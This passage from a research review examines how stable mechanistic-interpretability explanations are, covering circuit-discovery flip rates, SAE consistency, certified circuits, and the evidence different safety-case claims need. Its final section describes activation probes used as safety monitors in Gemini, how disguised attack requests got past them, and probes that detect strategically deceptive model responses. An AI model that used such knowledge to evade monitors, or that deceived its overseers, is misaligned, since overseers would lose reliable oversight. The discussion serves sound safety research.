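The core is incomplete, but a coarse test can miss this. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the core's own edges, its accuracy ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 across the five models. On their coarse test, which keeps all outgoing edges of the components where core edges start, it ranged from 0.51 to 0.99. Two circuits whose edges start at the same components get identical scores on this test, so it cannot show whether the differences between them matter.

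Full circuits can improve less under the coarse test, because they already averaged 0.88 to 0.96 in the four larger models with only their selected edges.

Other details of the test can also change the result. Mahale cites *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), which found that seemingly minor choices about ablation had large effects on faithfulness scores. A score therefore depends on the test method as well as the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite the same paper's warning that a good average score can hide failures on individual inputs.

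### Heads that match because of their numbering

Comparing circuits by their heads can make them look more similar than they are. Sheng and Fu compared circuits from the dense and sparse versions of their proof model by listing the ten heads with the most connections in each. On problems that both versions solved, the lists overlapped by 0.67 on average. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the software broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random instead, the overlap fell to 0.03.

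In an extreme case, a different head stands out in each circuit and all the others tie. Each list then contains its own standout head plus heads 1 to 9, so any two lists have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82, even though the circuits have nothing meaningful in common.

The models have 1,024 heads, so random lists of ten would overlap by about 0.005. The corrected figure of 0.03 is above that but still very low. In a separate analysis that scored individual weights and had no ties at the cut-off, the overlap was 0.006, almost exactly the level expected by chance. A sorting rule had made heads seem much more stable than groups of connections, which overlapped by 0.16.

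### How often the reported conclusion flips

Mahale asked whether two competent analysts who chose different settings would report the same conclusion. The study's statements for regulators come in three levels of detail. The coarsest names only the layers that contribute most, the middle adds how widely the computation is spread, and the finest adds which part of the prompt matters most. The circuits consist of edges at every level, so the study tests coarser wording, not coarser units.

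The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen circuits yield different statements. If n_c of the N circuits yield statement c, then

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose six of ten analysts report "early layers" and four report "late layers". Of the 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42 agree and the other 48 disagree, so the flip rate is 48/90, or 53%.

Mahale also proposes a criterion for when a company could file such a statement as evidence. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% of the defensible settings must yield the same statement. The ten analysts would fail because their most common statement has only 60%. The real circuits did worse:

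| Statement | Versions that occurred | Flip rate | Highest possible flip rate | Share of the most common version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers only | 3 | 57% | 67% | 48% |
| Layers and spread | 9 | 73% | 89% | 41% |
| Layers, spread and part of the prompt | 12 | 77% | 92% | 41% |

With k possible statements, the flip rate can be at most about 1 − 1/k. The flip rate is 86% of its maximum for the coarsest wording, 82% for the middle one and 84% for the finest. Coarser wording therefore lowers the flip rate mainly because it allows fewer possible statements.

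Even if every analyst agreed on one setting, the middle statement would still flip on most pairs. It would flip on 59% of pairs if they all used the same metric to evaluate circuits, and on at least 70% if they fixed any other single setting instead.

### How much of the disagreement comes from circuit size

The two most common statements in Mahale's middle version are "early layers, widely spread" (41%) and "late layers, concentrated" (28%). Both may be true, although Mahale calls them contradictory, because they mostly describe circuits of different sizes. 84% of the widely spread circuits point to early layers, and 74% of the concentrated ones point to late layers. The ten strongest edges could easily lie near the output even if most of a 10,000-edge circuit's activity is earlier, so analysts who keep different numbers of edges are partly answering different questions.

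When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate for the middle statement fell from 73% to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes had a flip rate of 42%, so the discovery methods find something real. But 27% was still above the 20% limit Mahale had set before running the study.

That average includes circuits with 5,000 or more edges, which all yield the same statement and so never flip. Pairs of 10-edge circuits flipped 45% of the time and account for almost nine tenths of all flips at fixed size. For circuits of 20 to 2,000 edges, the published counts imply a flip rate of about 46%. So when circuits are small enough for the statement to vary, two circuits of the same size often yield different statements.

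### Why the two studies disagree

Flipping statements would be less worrying if the circuits behind them were interchangeable. Mahale tested this by comparing which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts on average, but this was hardly more than chance, as measured by Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. Here it was 0.015, and Mahale concludes that the circuits do not do the same thing. The two studies differ in several ways that could explain their opposite conclusions:

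| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | Word frequency and the sample of prompts | The analyst's settings, prompt variant and sample of prompts |
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word | Indirect object identification |
| Discovery method | ACDC | Versions of edge attribution patching |
| Edges per circuit | About 400 to 3,600 | 10 to 10,000 |
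| Test of function | Accuracy in other conditions | Agreement on individual prompts |

Many of Mahale's circuits cannot do the task. A third of them have only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits pick the correct one of two names about 51% of the time, when chance is 50%. Two circuits that perform at chance will have a kappa near zero, but they are not competing explanations of how the model succeeds. By contrast, every circuit in the four larger Pythia models recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

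The way Mahale selected circuits may explain this. Just over half of the usable circuits came from the comprehensiveness metric, which conventionally measures how much performance drops when the circuit is removed. Almost every circuit passed on this metric, but only 22% passed on sufficiency. A circuit can be necessary for a task without being able to do it alone. The discovery method may also have contributed. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a version of edge attribution patching at the same circuit size as ACDC, accuracy was at most 0.15 in the four larger models.

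Weak circuits don't fully explain the low kappa, which stayed below 0.05 even for Mahale's largest circuits, which were about 95% accurate. But kappa is a poor measure when accuracy is this high. If one circuit answers every prompt correctly, its kappa with any circuit that makes mistakes is zero.

Circuits with different seeds may also have been tested on different prompts, since Mahale describes the effect of the seed as evaluation-set variability. With five seeds, that would apply to about 80% of pairs, and kappa for those pairs would be near zero even if the circuits were identical.

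The evidence from Bayat Makou and colleagues on individual prompts is not much stronger. Pairs of their circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, and the circuits' average accuracy was between 88% and 96%. Two circuits that make unrelated errors would agree on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples if each were 88% accurate, and on 92% if each were 96% accurate. Chance could therefore produce almost the whole reported range, so a kappa for these circuits might be low as well.

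So the findings are more compatible than the conclusions drawn from them. Two circuits can both copy words well in every condition and still make mistakes on different prompts. Whether to call them the same mechanism depends on how much those mistakes matter, and they matter most to someone investigating rare failures.

### Why many circuits can fit one behaviour

Some of this variety would remain even with perfect data. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) enumerated the candidate explanations for small networks that compute logical functions. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the results, several circuits could reproduce a single behaviour without error, one circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the causal tests on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with the size of the network.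 This problem is called non-identifiability because no amount of data about the behaviour would identify a single explanation.

In their later work on estimation variance, Méloux and colleagues warn that unstable circuits do not prove non-identifiability. Small samples and approximate scores also make circuits vary, and better methods could reduce that variation. Analysts can treat circuits as rival explanations only if each one works. Méloux and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct include cases that meet this condition and cases that don't.

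On a task where the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt, six of the seven settings produced circuits that disagreed with the full model on about 20% of examples. One of the six served as the reference, and the other five overlapped with it by 0.09 to 0.57, so they could be real alternatives. On indirect object identification, however, every circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of examples, so the low overlap on that task is between explanations that all failed.

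*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can have several circuits that share few edges but all reproduce its behaviour on a task. The proof assumes that the effects of edges approximately add up near the model's normal activations. There are so many ways to choose a set of edges that some very different sets must have nearly the same total effect. If the right answer leads by a clear margin, a small difference in the total does not change the output.

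For example, suppose 20 edges each add between 0 and 1 to the score of the right answer. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, and each choice adds a total of between 0 and 10. If that range is divided into 1,000 equal intervals, each interval contains 185 choices on average. The choices in one interval have totals within 0.01 of one another, so they will usually give the same answer.

A second prompt makes coincidental matches much rarer, because the edges have different effects on it and there are now a million possible pairs of intervals for the same 184,756 choices. Testing more prompts, or more of the output, can rule out many competing circuits. But in GPT-2 small, the number of ways to choose 1,000 edges has more than 1,900 digits, so even a test with hundreds of prompts might leave many circuits that match. The theorem shows only that such circuits exist. It doesn't show that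 discovery methods usually find them, or that the circuits would still agree on new kinds of input.

### Two circuits that share 4% of their edges

Chen and colleagues also looked for such circuits in GPT-2 small. After finding one circuit for indirect object identification, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 0.04, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. Each circuit chose the right name on every test example with all other edges set to zero. This is a demanding test because the corrupted values normally used in place of zeros let some information through.

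The circuits may be less independent than their overlap suggests. Removing either one from the model lowered accuracy to about 46%, even though all but 96 of the other circuit's edges remained in place. If the other circuit were a complete backup, accuracy should not have dropped this far. Either the shared edges are essential, or the other circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off.

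Further searches suggest that the edges shared by different circuits can do most of the task. Across 20 circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6%, only 11 edges appeared in all of them, out of 7,382 that appeared in any. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and these 11 edges alone scored over 90%.

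Chen and colleagues then reduced the 11 edges to three, which form a path from the input through the first MLP block and one attention head to the output. This path alone was 86.7% accurate. Removing any one of the three edges from the full model barely affected accuracy, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling, because removing one edge should already break the path. When they excluded all three edges from the search, they found no circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole task, but they did find good circuits for each of the two orders in which the names can appear. Some of the apparent variety in circuits may therefore come from treating two slightly different tasks as one.

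A stricter definition of success also left less room for different circuits, as the example with 20 edges would suggest. With another discovery method, circuits optimised only to give the right answer overlapped by as little as 0.06. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 0.34.

### Variants of a task that need different circuits

Changing a task's content can produce real differences. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, compared 136 pairs of task variants in GPT-2 small and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They varied features such as the number of people in a sentence or the position of the item the model had to recall. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

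In one case, the model read a list of boxes and their contents, then had to say what was in one of them. The circuit for the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that item but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. This need not contradict the copying results. A word's frequency does not change what the model has to do to copy it, whereas finding the eighth item may require a different computation from finding the first.

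Edge overlap poorly predicted which circuits would transfer. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

A single circuit can also combine different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about boxes and found one circuit for the mixture in the 8-billion-parameter model. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on boxes, so the two tasks do not share one mechanism. An analyst who kept finding the mixed circuit might wrongly take its stability and high scores as evidence of a single mechanism.

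Sheng and Fu found another difference that affects behaviour. In their sparse model, circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained units that were not in the circuits for the individual rules. Removing these units cut accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the individual rules stayed at 99.5% or higher.

### An experiment that could decide

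Mahale has planned a replication on Pythia-160m, one of the models in the copying study, but had not run it when the paper appeared. It would show whether the flip rate is similar in a second model, since the published result covers only one model and one task. As it repeats the same design, it would probably not settle whether the circuits are interchangeable. A more decisive experiment would apply both studies' tests to the same circuits:

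1. Find circuits for copying and for indirect object identification in the same model, varying both the prompts and the analyst's settings.
2. Keep only circuits that recover, say, 90% of the model's accuracy with their selected edges alone, and compare circuits of similar size.
3. Test every circuit on the same new prompts, including some that the full model gets wrong. Compare how strongly each circuit prefers the right answer, because this gives more information than whether it was right.
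4. Remove the circuits from the full model one at a time and then together.
5. Repeat the procedure on a model with two known mechanisms, to check that it can tell them apart.

If the circuits' preferences rise and fall together across prompts, and removing the edges they share disables all of them, Mahale's flips are mostly different descriptions of one mechanism. If the model still does the task when either circuit is removed, but fails when both are, it has two ways of doing it, and a report that describes only one is incomplete. If circuits that do the task well still respond differently to the same prompts, the choice of settings affects which computation the analyst describes, and agreeing on the wording of the statement will not fix that.

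## Whether fine explanations can be made stable without larger units

If fine explanations are unstable because the tools are immature, better tools should make them stable without larger units. Some researchers train SAEs under extra constraints, so that separate runs can reach fewer different solutions. Others run an existing discovery method many times and keep only the units that it selects consistently.

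### Average similarity between two dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field has been too pessimistic about SAEs and should measure their consistency routinely. Their measure, the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC), compares SAEs trained from different seeds:

1. Pair the features one-to-one for the highest total similarity, as Paulo and Belrose did, but using only the absolute cosine between decoder directions.
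2. Average the similarity over all the pairs.

The one-to-one rule prevents two features from sharing a partner. Suppose a₁ has a similarity of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.6 with b₂, while a₂ has 0.8 with b₁ and 0.1 with b₂. Matching each feature to its most similar partner would pair both with b₁ and give an average similarity of 0.85. The best one-to-one pairing matches a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, which gives an average of 0.7.

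Song and colleagues trained several types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 features each. TopK SAEs scored 0.80, while two random dictionaries of that size would score about 0.15. The most frequently active features averaged 0.96 and the rarest 0.51. A language model also rated how similar the descriptions of paired features were, from 1 to 10. The average was 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for the least similar pairs, so a high cosine usually reflects a shared meaning.

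Song and colleagues also prove that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary if they reconstruct the data perfectly and the data contain enough combinations of features. Real SAEs do not reconstruct perfectly, and nobody knows how many features a language model has, which matters in their experiments on artificial data:

| True features | Features in the SAE | Similarity to the true features | Similarity between runs |
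|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With too many features, every run found the true ones, but the extra ones differed between runs. Runs can therefore disagree even when all of them have found the right features. An analyst who knew which features were extra could discard them, but in a real model there is no list of true features to check against.

### Why other studies report much lower figures

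The overlaps of 42% and 30% that Paulo and Belrose reported are lower largely because they were measured differently. A pair of features with a cosine similarity of 0.6 adds 0.6 to the PW-MCC total but counts as a failure at a threshold of 0.7, and Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder directions to match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* reports all three measures for the same set of SAEs. The average best similarity is about 0.7, about 50% of features are above the 0.7 threshold, and about 35% are shared when the encoder directions must also match.

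Paulo and Belrose also used different dictionary sizes, 32,768 and 131,072 features. Song and colleagues tuned each type of SAE and kept the settings with the highest PW-MCC across three runs, so 0.80 is closer to the best achievable score than to a typical one. Gerasimov and colleagues used dictionaries of the same size on GPT-2 and found an average reappearance probability of 75%. The two results are roughly in line, and the 0.80 does not show that anyone has solved the problem.

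Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than SAEs trained with the older penalty method, while Gerasimov and colleagues found the reverse. The results may conflict because the penalty SAEs that Song and colleagues trained had many rarely active features, which lowered their average consistency. Until someone resolves the conflict, switching to TopK is not a dependable way to make explanations more stable.

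### Features built from real activations

An ordinary SAE can learn a feature in any direction, including one that is not close to any real activation. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every feature to be a weighted average of real activations. To keep this manageable, the method groups the activations into 32,000 clusters and uses weighted averages of the cluster centres. The strict version did not match ordinary SAEs at reconstruction, so a relaxed version lets each feature move a short distance from its average.

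Fel and colleagues tested image models only, with a measure almost identical to PW-MCC. These are their results for DINOv2 with 2,000 features:

| | TopK SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Stability across seeds | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Stable rank | 141.6 | 5.9 |
| Coherence | 0.73 | 0.97 |

The archetypal SAE is far more stable and reconstructs almost as well. The last two rows suggest that the dictionary has also changed in other ways. Coherence is the highest similarity between any two features in the same dictionary, so the archetypal SAE's high coherence means that it contains near-duplicates. Stable rank describes how evenly the features spread over different directions. The archetypal SAE's stable rank of 5.9 means that a single direction accounts for 1/5.9, or 17%, of the features' total squared length, compared with 0.7% for TopK. Fel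 and colleagues regard this as useful structure, but features that resemble one another are also easier to match by accident. The shared direction would give two unrelated features an average cosine of at most about 0.17, which is far too little to explain the stability score of 0.93 alone. Comparing trained archetypal dictionaries with random ones would show how much the shared direction contributes.

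Some of the agreement between runs may also come from their starting point. In the paper's pseudocode, each feature starts at one of the cluster centres, so if the runs shared the same centres, they also started with the same dictionary.

Better evidence that the features are meaningful comes from a test on collages of four objects, where Fel and colleagues knew which objects were present. They gave each SAE exactly one feature per type of object and checked whether some feature was active when that object was present. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal SAE and 81% for TopK. In this setting, at least, the constraint made the features more accurate as well as more consistent between runs.

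### Features in a fixed order

Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries. For example, the first 128 features must reconstruct the activations as well as they can on their own, and so must each larger group that contains them. Features within a group can still swap positions. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach et al., 2025) extends the rule to every feature, so that the first must do as well as possible alone, then the first two together, then the first three, and so on.

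An order helps when the activations vary more in some directions than in others, because the same direction then tends to come first in every run. If the activations spread evenly over a plane, as in the example of the arrows on a sheet of paper, there is no basis for putting one direction first, and different runs can still produce different directions.

In dictionaries of 4,096 features trained on Gemma 2 2B, ordered SAEs had more stable early features than Matryoshka SAEs, but their later features were less stable and their average stability across the whole dictionary was lower. Ordered SAEs also took more compute to train. They reconstructed slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared versions with similar reconstruction error. On Pythia-70M, the ordered SAEs' advantage over one kind of Matryoshka SAE disappeared after about 128 features, and another kind was more stable than the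 ordered SAEs.

One of the higher scores, an average similarity of 0.8, is misleading. It came from ordered SAEs trained on different text but from the same starting weights. Wang and colleagues suspect that training barely changes the later features, which would mean they match because they started as the same random numbers.

### Penalising large weights

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* adds a penalty on large weights to SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of features that met the strict rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. The number of such features rose much less, because the 35% counts only features that survived training, and about 90% did not. In one case, 1,699 of 16,384 features survived, so 35% is about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty.

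The paper suggests that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same dictionary, but does not test this. If so, the penalty works mainly by making the dictionary smaller, which is another way of making the explanations coarser.

The surviving features also seemed better for steering, with a success rate of 13.0% with the penalty, compared with 6.3% without it. However, the researchers excluded 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalised SAE because they had no valid description. Counting all of these as failures would lower the success rate to 8.0%.

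### How to certify a circuit

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, keep the discovery method and change how analysts use it:

1. Collect examples of the behaviour, such as 50 photographs of crocodiles.
2. Delete each example with a fixed probability, which is 60% for images, and run the discovery method on those that remain.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the method selects each unit.
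4. Include a unit if the method selects it in more than 95% of runs, and exclude it if the method selects it in fewer than 5%. Abstain on the rest, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

A statistical test accounts for the uncertainty in estimating these shares from 1,000 runs. The units are small in both kinds of model. They are edges in GPT-2 small and channels in image networks, where each channel responds to one pattern wherever it appears in the image.

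The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose that someone adds, removes or replaces r examples, and that p is the probability of deletion. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes every example that differs, so the run gives the same result as before. The share of runs that select a unit can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share was above a threshold τ, it stays above one half as long as

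r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the limit is 1.17, so the certificate covers one change to the 50 photographs. Anani and colleagues report limits of 8 to 59 changes for GPT-2 small when they delete 95% or 99% of the prompts.

The certificate guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that after any permitted change most runs would still select each included unit and omit each excluded one. The paper's proof covers only these majority decisions, which is weaker than its headline claim that the circuit itself remains unchanged. For example, one new photograph could lower the share of runs that select a unit from 96% to 56%. That is still a majority, but an analyst who repeated the whole procedure would now abstain on the unit and report a different circuit. The certificate also does not apply to a different discovery method or a retrained model.

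The largest limits for GPT-2 small have another problem. Anani and colleagues used 100 prompts per task, so at 99% deletion the average run has one prompt and about 37% of runs have none. No unit can then appear in more than 85% of runs, the lowest threshold they used, unless the software returns a circuit for an empty set or draws a new sample. Returning a default circuit would make some of the votes meaningless, and drawing a new sample would break the guarantee's assumption that prompts are deleted independently.

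### Smaller circuits, but not closer to the model

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones and at least as accurate. The image results are for the network ResNet-101. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers.

| Test | Full model's accuracy | Ordinary circuit's accuracy | Certified circuit's accuracy | Units in ordinary circuit | Units in certified circuit |
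|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% | 70% | 34% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% | 40% | 34% |
| GPT-2 small, indirect object identification | 100% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 13% |
| GPT-2 small, naming a later year | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% | 1% |

On images, including every unit that appeared in more than half of the runs worked less well than the strict threshold, so the threshold helped beyond averaging alone. On a vision transformer, however, certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points in peak accuracy.

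High accuracy does not make these circuits faithful. The full network recognises 7% of the ImageNet-A photographs, so a circuit that recognises 94% behaves very differently from the network it is supposed to explain. The researchers also tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class, so a circuit that always output "crocodile" would have scored 100% on crocodiles. For the ImageNet test, they reused the photographs from which they had found the circuits.

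### What an overlap of 0.973 leaves open

Anani and colleagues ran the whole procedure 40 times for each of 100 image classes, and the circuits had a mean overlap of 0.973. They present this as an answer to the instability that Méloux and colleagues found in circuit discovery, but they varied only the random deletions and kept the network, photographs and discovery method the same. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of a share near 95% is about 0.7 percentage points, so only units very close to the threshold can change.

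There is also no overlap figure for uncertified circuits to compare with the 0.973. The ordinary method scores all the photographs once, with no random deletion, so it would presumably return the same circuit every time, for an overlap of 1. The 0.973 therefore shows that 1,000 runs are enough, but not that certification made the circuits more stable.

Finding the circuits again from different kinds of photographs is a better test. Certified circuits generally had a higher median overlap than ordinary ones, although both varied widely on one of the datasets. Anani and colleagues made this comparison at the circuit sizes where certification had the largest advantage in accuracy, which may make the method look better than it is.

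### Features after a sentence is rephrased

Even a perfectly reproducible dictionary could give unstable explanations if small changes in wording activated different features. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, kept the model and the dictionary fixed and compared the 20 strongest features before and after rephrasing. The table gives the overlap, averaged over layers:

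| Model and tool | One synonym | Synonyms for all earlier content words | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

For the GPT-2 SAE, an overlap of 0.37 means about 11 of the 20 features remained, and 0.13 means about five did. These are the worst cases Ladner and Althoff could find in the range of activations spanned by a sentence's paraphrases, which includes points that no actual paraphrase produces. An average paraphrase would change fewer features.

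In these results, smaller dictionaries do not consistently have higher overlap. The Llama SAE has 131,072 features, eight times as many as the Gemma SAE and more than five times as many as the GPT-2 SAE, but its overlap lies between theirs. This is only weak evidence because each SAE is for a different model.

Ladner and Althoff then retrained the GPT-2 SAE at layer 6 to limit its largest possible error over the whole range of wordings. The guaranteed limit on reconstruction error fell by about 90%, and the average number of active features on the original wording fell from 74 to 14. The retrained SAE reconstructed the original sentences slightly less well.

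The features themselves were much harder to guarantee. Only two or three of the top 20 were certain to stay there for every wording in the range, though more may do so in practice. This figure is hard to interpret because only 14 features were active on average, so a list of 20 must include some inactive ones.

GPT-2 itself changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. Some of the change in features may therefore accurately reflect a change in the model, and a dictionary whose features never changed would not show it.

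### What agreement rules leave out

Keeping only the units on which runs agree raises stability almost by definition. Whether this discards anything useful depends on why the runs disagreed. If a unit was noise from the search, the analyst loses nothing by dropping it. But a unit can also be inconsistent across runs because the model relies on it only for certain inputs, and dropping it then removes a real part of the explanation.

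Suppose the discovery method selects a unit only when the sample contains at least one of the m photographs that use it. At 60% deletion, the chance of this is 1 − 0.6ᵐ, which is 92% for five photographs and 95.3% for six. A unit that matters for five of the 50 photographs therefore cannot pass the 95% threshold, however important it is for those five. Discovery methods usually average scores over the sample, so in practice a unit probably has to matter for more than six.

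Certification can also remove the part of an explanation that an auditor most needs. In the circuit for digital watches, the channels on which the procedure abstained responded mostly to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with watches. Anani and colleagues call these cues spurious and count their removal as a benefit. Removing them does help someone who wants a cleaner watch detector, but if the network uses wrists to recognise watches, a faithful explanation has to include them.

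Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionary has the same weakness, because it leaves out features that rarely recur. Averaging attributions over retrained models loses information about which input a particular model relies on.

The constraints in archetypal and ordered SAEs can exclude a correct answer, even though these methods do not discard units by vote. An archetypal dictionary cannot contain a feature that is far from every average of real activations, and an ordered SAE may suppress equally good features if its order is wrong. All the runs would then make the same mistake, so a test across seeds would not reveal it.

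Analysts can avoid much of the loss from voting by publishing the rejected units too. The certification procedure already sorts units into included, excluded and undecided, and records how often each was selected. An analyst could use the included units as the main explanation and check which inputs activate the undecided ones. A unit that matters consistently for a small group of inputs may belong to a rare mechanism, while one that matters only some of the time on the same inputs is more likely to be noise.

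## Which units different safety claims need

What an explanation has to establish determines how fine its units must be and how much instability an analyst can accept. Developers of AI systems increasingly set this out in a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence consists of facts a reviewer can trust, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim.

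Suppose a developer has built a filter that looks for requests for help with cyberattacks:

- Claim: the filter misses fewer than 1% of these requests.
- Evidence: it missed 4 of 1,000 in a test.
- Argument: real requests resemble the test requests, so the true miss rate is below about 0.9% with 95% confidence.

The arithmetic is right, but the claim may still be false if attackers write differently from the people who wrote the test. An explanation of the model's internals can supply evidence, for instance if the filter reads the model's activations. It can also support the argument, by giving a reason to expect the same result on new requests. Four kinds of claim make different demands on it:

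| Claim | Unit it needs | What has to stay stable |
|---|---|---|
| A known property is present now | A direction in one layer | Accuracy on new kinds of input |
| Nothing dangerous is present | Every learned feature, and whatever the features leave out | Coverage, when the analyst retrains the tool or changes the inputs |
| The model behaves well for a reason that will last | The specific mechanism | The mechanism, on untested inputs and after updates to the model |
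| This is how the system decides | Whatever the reader can reason with | The conclusion, when another analyst repeats the work |

### A known property is present now

For a claim about presence, the analyst knows which property to look for and can collect labelled examples to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. A linear probe on one layer computes the score w · h + b, where h is the activation vector, and training chooses w and b to separate examples with the property from examples without it. The probe does not show which heads or neurons produced the signal, but this kind of claim does not require that.

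Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in user prompts. The probes did better on prompts that differed from those used in training, which led the researchers to give SAEs lower priority in 2025. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports a similar result over a range of datasets. SAEs sometimes won on a single dataset, but adding them to a set of simpler methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also looked promising for spotting spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but the researchers later got similar results without them.

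This is probably because a probe uses labels to find the direction that matters. An SAE trains without labels, so it may spread the property over many features or leave it in the part of the activation that it fails to reconstruct. An analyst who already has labels therefore gains little from the finer units.

Probes have since gone into commercial use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the probes now running in public versions of Gemini. The paper's probes read one layer near the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash, score each token, and combine the scores to classify the whole prompt.

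Choosing a layer caused less trouble than combining token scores. Suppose each token in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt that is half harmful, the average is 2. If the same 100 harmful tokens sit in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is −0.9993, almost the same as the −1 of a completely harmless prompt. Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but can cause false alarms. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a high score, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of a false alarm.

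Kramár and colleagues saw both problems in probes that they had trained only on short prompts:

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the whole prompt | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest-scoring window of ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest-scoring single tokens | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |

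The probes also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of window size. But it suggests that granularity matters in the text as well as in the network, and that an intermediate window size can work best. Training on long prompts also helped, but took 22 times the resources.

Instability across the probe's own seeds was a minor problem. Kramár and colleagues trained each design from 100 seeds and kept the seed with the lowest validation error. This lowered the weighted error by a median of 0.003 compared with a typical seed, while changing the design from simple averaging to the best alternative lowered it from 0.064 to 0.025. They measured only accuracy, so probes trained from different seeds may well have learned different directions. That is harmless for a claim about presence, because two probes that classify inputs the same way are interchangeable.

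A new kind of input can undermine the claim. The probe that Google DeepMind selected missed 42% of requests that another model had disguised. Full language models reading the prompts also missed some of these requests, with Gemini 2.5 Flash missing 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 34%. Over all the tests, the probe's weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Flash, but the probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. Passing Flash the roughly 8% of prompts on which the probe was unsure gave a lower error than either alone, though the error bars are wide.

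Even an accurate probe can be weak evidence about a single flagged response if the property it detects is rare. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite a study in which linear probes caught 95% to 99% of strategically deceptive responses and falsely flagged 1% of honest ones. Suppose that 100 responses in a million are deceptive. The probes would flag 95 to 99 of them, along with about 10,000 honest responses, so only about 1% of the flagged responses would be deceptive. If one response in a hundred were deceptive, about half of the flagged responses would be. A safety case that relies on a probe therefore needs an estimate of how common the property is and a plan for checking flagged responses.

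### Nothing dangerous is present

A probe for deception cannot rule out a danger that nobody has thought to label. A claim that a danger is absent requires coverage, meaning a search that would probably have found the danger if it existed.

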